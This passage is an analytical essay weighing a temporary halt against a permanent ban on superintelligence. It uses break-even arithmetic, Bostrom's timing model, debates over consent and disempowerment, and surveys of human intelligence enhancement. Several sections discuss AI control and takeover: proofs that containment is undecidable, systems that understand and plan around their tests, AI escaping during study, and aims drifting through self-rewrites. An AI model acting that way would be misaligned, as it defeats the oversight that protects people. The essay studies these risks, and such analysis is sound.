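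Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head. If a five-year pause held growth to 2% instead of 10%, it would cost about 1.4 years of today's income by the time it ended. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1.4 percentage points would make up for that loss, though people would also remain poorer for some time afterwards than they would have been without the pause.

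### The cost of one year

Sixty million deaths a year is 0.73% of 8.2 billion people. If superintelligence would end all such deaths as soon as it arrived, 0.73% of people would die because of a year's delay, while extinction would kill everyone. For people now alive, the delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.73 percentage points.

The exact figure is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have been killed by the AI. If p is the risk of extinction without a delay, and D is the share of living people who die during it, the risk has to fall by

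(1 − p) × D ÷ (1 − D)

A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.66 percentage points when that risk starts at 10%, but by only 0.07 points when it starts at 90%. So someone as pessimistic as MIRI needs to expect only a very small reduction in risk to favor waiting a year.

The break-even figure also depends on what superintelligence could do. It falls by about half if superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths. It falls further if superintelligence would cure diseases without greatly extending lives, because most people who die in a given year are old. For example, if they would have gained ten years each, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, a year's delay would break even at about 0.18 percentage points.

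### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then gives people more years on average than never launching it if

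(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Most governments would have the further option of waiting while alignment research makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). The risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same proportion each year, at a continuous rate r. The best time to wait is

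t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, the model recommends launching at once. The table gives the wait for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
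| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, which is the value his formula gives.) Waits are short when research is fast, because the danger soon passes, and also when research achieves almost nothing, because waiting then barely reduces the risk. Waits are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly, which is roughly what many alignment pessimists expect.

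In those cases, small changes to the assumptions can greatly change the advice. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the recommended wait rises from 31 years to 93, and at a 50% risk with no progress, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching. Another version also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good and that people dislike gambling with their lives. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the recommended wait is then 46 years, although launching at that point would still have about a 60% chance of killing everyone.

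The assumed death rate also shortens the waits. Bostrom chose one in 40, or 2.5% a year, to give an average of 40 more years of life. That is more than three times the real rate of 0.73%, so it counts many people as dying in the next few years who would really die decades from now. If the formula uses 0.73% instead, the wait at a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from eight months to almost 12 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

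Bostrom expects alignment research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI were available now and carried a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. At a risk of 80% or more, it would be 6.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully.

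The advice to build AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it assumes that people can safely study the finished system. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system powerful enough to teach researchers what they need to know may already be powerful enough to escape. Leahy would say that a careless experiment or a theft could end the pause. The case for reaching AGI quickly is therefore least convincing to people who think alignment is very hard.

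### Five years, fifty years or for ever

More people would die during a long halt than a short one, and if the halt is long enough, no reduction in risk can make up for the deaths. About half of the people now alive are over 30. In fifty years they would be over 80 and most would be dead, along with some of the younger half, so roughly half of the people alive today would die before a fifty-year halt ended. The table shows the results of the break-even formula for three delays, again assuming that superintelligence would end all deaths.

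| Length of delay | Share of living people who die first | Fall needed from a 10% risk | Fall needed from a 50% risk | Fall needed from a 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.73% | 0.66 points | 0.37 points | 0.07 points |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 50 years | About 50% | Impossible | 50 points | 10 points |

If the risk from AI is 10%, people now alive would lose more from a fifty-year halt than they would gain, even if it removed the risk entirely. The halt would be worthwhile for them at a 90% risk if it reduced that risk to 80%. Pessimists and optimists about AI risk can therefore disagree about a long halt even if they share every assumption about medicine. People would lose much less from a five-year pause, but anyone who thinks alignment needs decades of work will expect less benefit from it.

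A permanent prohibition never delivers the benefits, so the relevant comparison is Bostrom's between launching now and never launching. For people now alive, prohibition is better only if the risk is above 97%, or above 33% if superintelligence would add just 20 years of life. MIRI's estimate of more than 90% falls between those thresholds, so even people who accept that estimate would need to decide how much they think superintelligence could extend life.

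### People who are not yet born

Delay looks far less harmful if we care about future generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

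The two papers reach such different answers because they count different people, and the earlier one already noted that concern for living people gives speed more weight. Most people probably care about both groups. If someone values all future generations F times as much as everyone now alive, and a year's delay costs those generations almost nothing, it breaks even at roughly

0.73 ÷ (1 + F) percentage points

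The figure is 0.37 if future generations matter as much as the living, and 0.07 if they matter nine times as much. On the view in the 2003 paper, it is less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

This supports a very long halt, but not a permanent one. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. If people need superintelligence to settle the galaxies, a permanent prohibition would itself be a loss of that kind, unless there are moral reasons never to build it.

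Critics object that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sets future generations aside. On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, rather than the view he would endorse overall. He also thinks governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they serve everyone who might ever live.

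Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that at least a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That seems reasonable, and few people would knowingly accept anything like a 97% risk. But a majority might overlook the people who lose most from waiting. As Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from a gamble, and the old and the sick may not live until the gamble is safer.

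### Other catastrophes

A halt would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might have reduced. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples, and concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk only if AI's share of it is large. A year's delay makes extinction less likely overall when it reduces the risk from AI by more than

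b × (1 − p)

where b is the yearly chance of extinction from everything else.

Suppose b, the yearly chance of extinction from dangers other than AI, is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Those dangers would then have a 0.5% chance of causing extinction during a five-year pause, 4.9% during a fifty-year halt, and 63% over a thousand years of prohibition. A fifty-year halt would be well worth the added danger if it cut the risk from AI from 90% to 50%, but it would do more harm than good if the risk from AI was only 2% to begin with. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

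A pandemic or nuclear war would also matter greatly to people alive today, even if most of them survived it. Stronger AI could help protect people from such disasters, but developing it could also make them more likely. Bostrom warns that systems close to AGI could help more people make biological weapons, or raise tensions enough to start a major war. Halting development before such systems exist would avoid some of this danger, but halting it afterwards could leave people facing the new weapons without the stronger AI that might have defended against them.

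### What existing AI could recover

If existing AI and ordinary medical research prevented a tenth of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, the break-even figure for a year's delay would fall by about a tenth, from 0.73 to 0.66 points. Nobody knows the real share. A treatment for ageing would make the largest difference. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die in fifty years of alignment research than die in ten years at today's rates. Narrow medical AI might help find such a treatment during a halt.

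Gan's model suggests that AI's customers would also lose little from a short delay. In one scenario, a company spends 7.5 months using all its computing power for safety research, then develops its models along the original path. Its supply of chips keeps growing, so it can later do the original development work with a smaller share of them. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. In a more cautious version, which allows for less productive safety research, they lose 13%, but the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. These numbers rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

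In both versions, customers go without AI services for part of the time, whereas a halt on training would let them keep using existing models. Keeping those models in use would recover more of the value during a short pause, when many businesses would still be learning what they can do. After fifty years, the models would probably be a poor substitute for what superintelligence could have provided. They would also carry some risk, because in Gan's model a deployed system adds danger with each month of use.

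## Pausing superintelligence or never building it

A permanent ban would give up everything a safe superintelligence could provide, so its supporters have to explain why a halt until alignment is solved would not be enough. Some argue that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Others think that people would lose their role in the world even if it could be controlled, that nobody has the right to build one on everyone's behalf, or that a world run by humans is worth keeping for its own sake.

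### What computer scientists have proved

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for years that nobody can fully control advanced AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on several fields to support this claim. One of its examples is the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither follow nor refuse without disobeying. No machine can therefore carry out every possible order to the letter. But this is little evidence of danger, since a machine that replied that the order made no sense would harm nobody.

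The more serious results descend from Alan Turing's proof, published in the 1930s, that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this to harm. Suppose someone had a checker that always knew whether running a given program would hurt people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

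1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

The new program hurts people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

This proof is about a single method that has to be right about every program, so it leaves open whether people could prove that a particular program is safe. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for alignment. They also concluded that developers could build infinitely many aligned systems by starting from parts proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways that keep the whole aligned. In the simplest design, a second program judges each output and replaces any bad one with something harmless.

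However, Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists, and nobody knows how to write a program that detects every unacceptable thing a superintelligence might do. Developers also train today's systems and then examine the result, rather than assembling them from proven parts, which makes these systems close to the arbitrary program in the theorem. I think this is a good argument against building superintelligence by present methods, but not a reason to rule out better ones.

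Real computers have limited memory, so in theory a checker could try every case, but this rarely helps in practice. An input of 300 bits, less than a line of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states formally that checking a fixed, finite system is possible but takes far too much computation in the worst case.

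Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must admit only programs that will never open a safe. The gatekeeper can catch any program that opens the safe by watching it for long enough, but has no method that identifies every program that never will. For example, one program looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To confirm that this program is safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

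Pérez-Acle then generated 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe program whose behaviour he could establish. But he also tested programs that ran the gatekeeper on themselves and then did the opposite of what it predicted. Every gatekeeper that took a shortcut failed against the program written to defeat it, at every time limit he tried.

Pessimists fear this kind of system, one that understands its tests and plans around them. But a gatekeeper can reject any program it cannot confirm is safe. Pérez-Acle points out that a cautious list can exclude every dangerous program by also excluding some harmless ones, a loss that is easy to accept when the alternative might be extinction.

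### From imperfect control to certain disaster

Without a general proof of safety, developers would have to accept some chance of error. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case this chance could be arbitrarily small but never zero. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that any such chance is too much, because a superintelligence would find and exploit the smallest gap. He builds on the 2022 version of Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that what matters is whether a solution is good enough.

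Yampolskiy told Hunt that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. These numbers are his judgement that the problem is extremely hard, not the result of a theorem. Many people who want only a temporary halt would share that judgement. Hunt asks for a worldwide pause while people debate AI safety, not a permanent ban.

The argument from imperfect control to disaster is stronger if the system faces the same small risk repeatedly. Suppose a superintelligence keeps rewriting itself, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its aims. These risks compound, as the yearly risks to a halt do, so its aims have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, and that chance falls towards zero as the rewrites continue. But the risk need not stay constant. If it started at 1% and halved with each rewrite, the total risk would never exceed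 2%. The outcome therefore depends on whether the system gets better at preserving its aims quickly enough, which the impossibility theorems don't settle.

### Machines that need a different planet

*The convergent dynamic we missed*, by Remmelt Ellen, presents an argument by the systems theorist Forrest Landry about AI that no longer needs people because it runs the mines, factories and power stations that replace its worn-out parts. Over time, those parts and their software change. Some changes happen to alter the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts last or multiply, and these changes spread whether or not any AI intended it. Machines tolerate, and often need, conditions that would kill people, such as extreme heat during manufacture and toxic chemicals, so the planet would drift towards conditions that suit machines.

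The AI could try to correct the drift, but it can detect and model only a small fraction of its own effects on the world, and the harmful changes its checks miss would survive. Landry estimates that the process would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

One critic replied that deliberate engineering works much faster than natural selection, and that a large population of AI copies could inspect one another and switch off any that had become corrupted. Ellen answered that such checks work well for a flipped bit but not for vaguer faults, such as the combined side effects of many automated factories. The critic also suggested that an aligned AI could move its industry to other planets or, if all else failed, shut itself down. Ellen said this assumed the point in dispute, that an AI could stay aligned long enough to do either.

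The disagreement comes down to two rates. If harmful variants multiply at a rate s and the AI's checks remove them at a rate c, they take over only when

s > c

To show that control is impossible in principle, Landry and Ellen would need to prove it for every system anyone could build, but they have only given reasons to fear it in systems we can imagine. A commenter on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* similarly objected that the argument showed practical difficulty, not logical impossibility. As a counterexample, the commenter cited cows in India, which most Hindus have declined to eat for many generations although they would be good food. Ellen replied that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI now. That is true, but better knowledge sometimes overcomes practical obstacles, so practical impossibility is a reason to pause rather than to stop permanently.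 The organisers of a 2025 *Limits to Control workshop*, which invited both Landry and Yampolskiy, still listed formalising the subject among their aims.

Landry's argument also applies to different systems from those a ban on superintelligence would cover. A machine economy might sustain itself without being smarter than people, and a superintelligence might still depend on factories that people own and run. If Landry is right, the permanent ban should be on machine industry that can reproduce without us.

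### Losing control to obedient systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might also lose power without any AI disobeying them. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens. A firm that keeps humans in charge of every purchase loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that drafts its own rules falls behind one that lets AI do it. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, but together these steps could leave people with little influence over anything.

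In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the related point that individually aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. He cites an experiment with models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but scored worse on ethics. He also worries that people's values will shift as they use AI, until they approve of arrangements they would once have refused. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies are decent evidence that today's training does not carry over to groups, but weaker evidence about what aligned superintelligences would do.

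An optimist would say that a superintelligence that did what humanity intends would warn people that they were losing control and help them keep it. This is a fair answer if there is only one such system and it serves everyone. It is less convincing if every company and government has its own system that does what its owner wants, because each system would help its owner compete, and no owner could slow down alone without falling behind.

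But a permanent ban on superintelligence would not solve this problem either, because much of the handover could happen with AI no smarter than people, including models that would stay in use during a halt. Disempowerment is a better argument for rules about which decisions humans must keep, and for requiring those rules before a halt ends, than for a permanent ban. Without that requirement, governments might lift the halt as soon as engineers were satisfied.

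Großmann objects to MIRI's demand for a stop until alignment is solved, because he thinks no one will solve it once and for all. He wants governments and developers to keep watching AI's effects and to strengthen institutions as they go. That is sensible for harms people can recover from, but Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people could not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

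### Who may decide for everyone

Even a company whose superintelligence was probably safe would be imposing a risk of death, and a transformed world, on billions of people who had never agreed to either. This is why the Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public support as well as scientific agreement. The objection applies to governments too, since the United States and China together have only a little over a fifth of the world's population.

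People can give consent as well as withhold it, though, so an argument from consent normally supports a halt until enough people agree. It supports a permanent ban only if everyone must agree, because someone among eight billion people will always refuse. We don't usually require unanimity before imposing risks on the public, although those risks don't usually include extinction. A large majority in most countries seems a more reasonable standard, perhaps with extra weight for those who would bear the most risk.

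People not yet born cannot consent to either superintelligence or a ban on it. They can repeal a ban they inherit, but they may be unable to switch off a superintelligence. That is a strong reason not to build one without very broad agreement, and also a reason to leave our descendants able to decide the question for themselves.

Even a willing world would have to decide whose intentions the system should follow. Großmann discusses a proposal to use principles from a fair process instead of one fixed set of values, and objects that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. He is right that it moves the problem, but defining a fair process seems easier than agreeing on values, since people with very different values still accept elections and courts.

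### A world run by people

Some people would reject superintelligence even if it were safe and popular. They value humans governing themselves, making their own discoveries and living with their own mistakes, and they think much of this would lose its real stakes once a far better mind could do it all for us. Better alignment research would not answer this objection, so the objection supports never building superintelligence more directly than the other arguments do.

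The strength of this argument depends on what people would be giving up. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, treating each year under human rule as worth twice as much would lower the risk at which never launching becomes the better choice only from about 97% to about 94%. Someone who favours prohibition on these grounds must think that a short self-governed life is far better than a long one under a superintelligence, or that humanity's independence matters apart from how well individual lives go. Both views are coherent, but a government would struggle to justify either to a citizen with a fatal disease.

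### Why some supporters of a halt reject permanence

Yudkowsky and Soares strongly support a halt, but they neither expect nor want it to last forever. In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that other technologies are advancing too, and that biotechnology may produce significantly smarter people after a few decades. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of ability indefinitely would require draconian control over what people think and do.

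They would oppose it even if it didn't. They think humanity's descendants deserve to become whatever they wish and to build a civilisation among the stars. They say many people present a choice between racing ahead with AI and fading out on a single planet, and they reject that choice.

A defender of prohibition could answer that banning one technology doesn't require freezing everything else, and that a taboo might gradually replace inspections. The arithmetic of repeated rewrites applies here as well. A ban with a constant yearly risk of collapse will eventually fail, but if the risk started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth each year, the ban would have about an 82% chance of never failing. However, better methods of building AI increase the risk. Anyone who says control of an AI must fail in the long run also has to explain how a ban could keep controlling everyone who might build one.

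For Yudkowsky and Soares, the halt only has to last long enough to raise human intelligence.

### How much the wording matters

The main proposals differ in what would bring the restriction to an end.

| Proposal | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill | No stated condition, so Congress would have to repeal it |
| Pause on other advanced AI in the same bill | A working regulator with clear rules and a process for reviewing models |
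| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement on safety, and strong public support |
| MIRI's position, as Großmann quotes it | The alignment problem "has been solved" |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | A decision by all council members, at first the United States and China |
| *A Narrow Path* | Twenty years, unless governments extend it |

The Sanders-Casar bill would also have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. The department could do this only if people could still switch the system off.

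A "permanent" ban may not last, because no legislature can stop a later one from repealing its laws. A pause that ends only when alignment is "solved" could last forever, depending on what "solved" means. If it means having a method that can certify any AI, the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues shows that the condition can never be met. Strong evidence about one particular design would be a weaker condition, which somebody might meet. If a treaty left the word undefined, one government could read it as a pause and another as a prohibition, and they would not realize until later that they disagreed.

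The wording also affects who has to act. Under a permanent ban, people who want superintelligence must win a vote to change the law. Under a conditional halt, a company can announce that it has met the condition, putting pressure on the scientists who have to judge the claim. This makes a conditional halt easier to end by mistake. But it gives governments a reason to keep funding alignment research, and gives those who want superintelligence an alternative to repeal or cheating. It can also attract people like Marcus, who object more to a permanent ban than to a halt.

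Drafters could reduce the risk of ending the ban by mistake by making it harder to lift than to keep. Meeting the technical condition would only allow a vote, and the ban would stay in force unless a large majority of countries voted to lift it. The harder procedure is justified because governments can reconsider a ban every year but may be unable to reverse a decision to build superintelligence.

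## Making humans more intelligent first

In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares express the hope that smarter researchers might notice more of their own blind spots and develop a theory of intelligence strong enough to rely on before anyone could test it. Builders of space probes already have theories that strong in their own field.

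Enhanced people might help even if they could not solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be better at designing treaties and institutions, and think that faster progress in medicine and technology would give people less reason to risk building superintelligence.

### The level they want

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be enough. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the nonprofit Berkeley Genomics Project to promote genetic enhancement, calls for many people seven standard deviations above the average, which would be an IQ of 205 (Benson-Tilsen, 2024, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*). The standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and on an IQ test, where the average is 100, it is 15 points. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the average and about one in a trillion is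 seven, so probably nobody alive has reached that level.

No test could confirm that someone had an IQ seven standard deviations above the mean. IQ scores rank people against others, and nobody can calibrate a test at a level that occurs once in a trillion people. Benson-Tilsen treats IQ as an imperfect but measurable stand-in for the ability to solve hard problems. He stops at seven standard deviations because larger changes would add unnecessary risk.

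Other methods can raise IQ a little for much less money. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) pointed out that a charity that reduces lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be a fantastic use of money, but removing lead does little to raise the highest IQs that people reach.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy a weak form of enhancement. An IVF clinic fertilises a woman's eggs, removes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. The parents use the scores to choose which embryo to implant. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), the American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence alongside tests for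 about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) gives Nucleus's figures. Among ten embryos, the one with the highest score should have an IQ 14.3 points above the one with the lowest, on average. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one is half that, about 7.2 points. Nucleus's score explains about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. If that is right, the higher-scoring of two embryos would be the more intelligent one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

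In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Porneso (2026) says in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called such promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

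Selecting from more embryos would help only slightly. According to Nucleus's figures, the best of 100 embryos would be about 12 points above the average one, the best of 1,000 about 15, and the best of a million about 23. A much larger gain requires repeating the selection or editing the DNA directly.

### Repeated selection and editing

Both methods would use stem cells, which multiply in the laboratory and can turn into other kinds of cell. To repeat the selection, scientists would first put stem cells through meiosis, the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm. Meiosis shuffles the DNA and halves the number of chromosomes in each cell. They would then read the DNA, keep the cells with the best scores, fuse them in pairs, and start again. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise the score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. But nobody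 can yet make human cells go through meiosis in the laboratory and then keep multiplying.

Editing would change the variants one at a time. Benson-Tilsen (2025) says in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* that nearly every variant changes IQ by less than half a point, so a gain of 50 points would take more than 100 successful edits. Geneticists often know only that one of about five neighbouring variants is responsible for an effect. If they had to guess each time, they would need about 500 edits.

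Current tools struggle with far fewer edits. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that when scientists inject the gene-editing tool CRISPR into an embryo, it may change some cells and miss others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't tell whether the rest are healthy. Stem cells would avoid this problem, because scientists could grow a colony from one edited cell and read the DNA of some of the colony's cells. Newer tools are also more accurate. In one study of adult body cells, fewer than one edit in 500 caused an unintended insertion or deletion.

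The hardest step is correcting the cell's epigenetic marks, chemical tags on DNA that help to switch genes on and off. Even with the right DNA sequence, a cell can grow into a healthy baby only if these marks are right too. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and a baby needs both sets. Benson-Tilsen guesses that between several dozen and a couple of hundred marks matter, but biologists don't know exactly which ones, or how to correct them in an ordinary cell. In cloning, wrong marks can stop an embryo from developing. The scientists who made Dolly the sheep put the nuclei of 277 adult cells into eggs, and got 29 early embryos and one lamb.

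### Eggs and sperm from the laboratory

The body resets these marks when it makes eggs and sperm, so scientists might solve the problem by reproducing that process in the laboratory. They would turn blood or skin cells into stem cells, turn those into the precursors of eggs or sperm, and grow the precursors among supporting cells until they mature. In 2016 a Japanese team did this with mouse skin cells and produced healthy pups, which later had pups of their own.

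Researchers have not got that far with human cells. The start-up Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had grown immature eggs inside miniature ovaries made entirely from stem cells, but it has not yet brought the eggs to maturity.

Lab-grown sperm are at a similar stage. Wen (2026), in *实验室培养精子* ("Growing Sperm in the Laboratory"), describes how a University of Pennsylvania team mixed human precursor cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into the kidneys of live mice. Six months later, the human cells had become spermatogonia, which can eventually give rise to sperm. The European Animal Research Association's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* adds that some had begun meiosis, but none matured. The team suspects that mouse tissue sends human cells the wrong signals, so the next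 step is to grow human supporting cells too. Others have claimed to make human sperm in the laboratory. Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, covers researchers' examination of those claims and the remaining safety problems.

### What ten standard deviations would achieve

Suppose selection raises a polygenic score by S standard deviations, and the score explains a share V of the differences in IQ between people. The expected gain is

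IQ points = 15 × S × √V

The square root appears because V is the square of the correlation between the score and IQ. Benson-Tilsen uses a score that explains just over 12% of the differences, which gives a correlation of about 0.35. He rounds this down to one third, so ten standard deviations of selection become 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points.

This would give a child of average parents an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 already has. That gain is less than halfway to his goal. Starting with gifted parents would help, but the rest would have to come from stronger selection or a better score.

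The 12% figure may also overstate the effect of the genetic variants in the score. Parents who did well at school tend to give their children books and money as well as genes, so a variant that is common in such families can seem to have an effect that actually comes from the books or money. Comparing siblings is a fairer test because they share a home. Benson-Tilsen accepts that his estimates should fall in proportion if part of the correlation is not causal. The table includes a case in which half of the 12% comes from family background, a share chosen only for illustration.

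| Score | Share explained | Gain from ten standard deviations of selection | Selection needed to gain seven standard deviations of IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the 12% is causal | 6% | 37 points | 29 |
| Benson-Tilsen's 2024 figure, unrounded | 12% | 52 points | 20 |
| Benson-Tilsen's 2025 figure | 16% | 60 points | 17.5 |
| Nucleus, between siblings | 19% | 65 points | 16 |

Nucleus tested its polygenic score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. If the result holds up, it strengthens Benson-Tilsen's arithmetic because it comes from comparing siblings. But all the siblings had European ancestry, and polygenic scores predict less well for other groups.

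A more serious doubt is that the formula may not work so far outside the range of the data. It assumes that each helpful variant adds the same amount however many others a person has. Nobody has had a score ten standard deviations above the average, so this assumption hasn't been tested at that level. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon (2026), one critic called it a grave error to assume that small effects will keep adding up without side effects, which could take decades to measure.

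Evolution gives another reason for caution, because natural selection would probably have already spread any simple genetic change that made people more intelligent without drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen answers that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that burns more energy was a danger to people who often went hungry, but it is hardly a problem for people with plenty of food. He agrees that there is a limit, and that pushing IQ too high would cause severe physical problems. Human biology clearly permits Einstein's level of ability, since some people have reached it, but there is no such evidence for seven standard deviations above the mean.

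Parents could use some of the selection to protect a child's health without losing most of the gain in intelligence. This is because the squares of the amounts of selection applied to different traits add up to the square of the total. In an example from Benson-Tilsen, five standard deviations of selection could raise IQ by 30 points. Alternatively, the same total could raise IQ by 24 points and improve three health traits by about half a standard deviation each.

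### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. One is to edit the same variants in the brain cells of a living person. Doctors would have to get the editing tool into an enormous number of cells without damaging their DNA, and nobody knows how. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations. He also mentions drugs that might give adults back a child's ability to learn, but no one has identified the right molecules.

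Brain implants read and write electrical signals through electrodes. Connecting a brain to a computer would not obviously make someone a better thinker, because programmers don't know what the computer should do with the signals. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in linking distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. Today's implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks linking parts of one brain would probably take more than a million to have a large effect. Their electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people might take a hundredth as many connections, but it might amount to little more than very good conversation.

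Surgeons might instead add brain tissue by transplanting at least 100 million neurons grown in the laboratory. *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice* (Delange, 2026) reports that human tissue grew and connected with the nervous system in mice engineered to have no cerebral cortex. This result is encouraging for the repair of damaged brains, but it is weaker evidence that extra tissue would improve a healthy one.

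Benson-Tilsen doubts that any of these methods would be faster than genetic selection without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn from billions of existing people, whereas each experiment on an adult might take a year and produce a single result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would help a person do philosophy.

### Copying a brain into a computer

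Brain emulation would involve scanning a human brain in detail, simulating its neurons on a computer, and then improving the software. The simulated person could think faster than a biological one, and many copies could run at once. Benson-Tilsen says scientists partly understand what a neuron does within a second but know little about the changes that take more than five seconds, which thinking also depends on.

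He considers emulation the most dangerous method. A partial success might teach people how to build AGI. Engineers would also fill gaps in the scan with whatever seemed to work, and the parts of the brain most involved in values are among the hardest to model accurately. The resulting emulation might reason like a person without caring about the same things. A halt would probably have to restrict this research too, since a sped-up mind that can copy and rewrite itself would pose many of the dangers of a superintelligence.

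### Forty years or more

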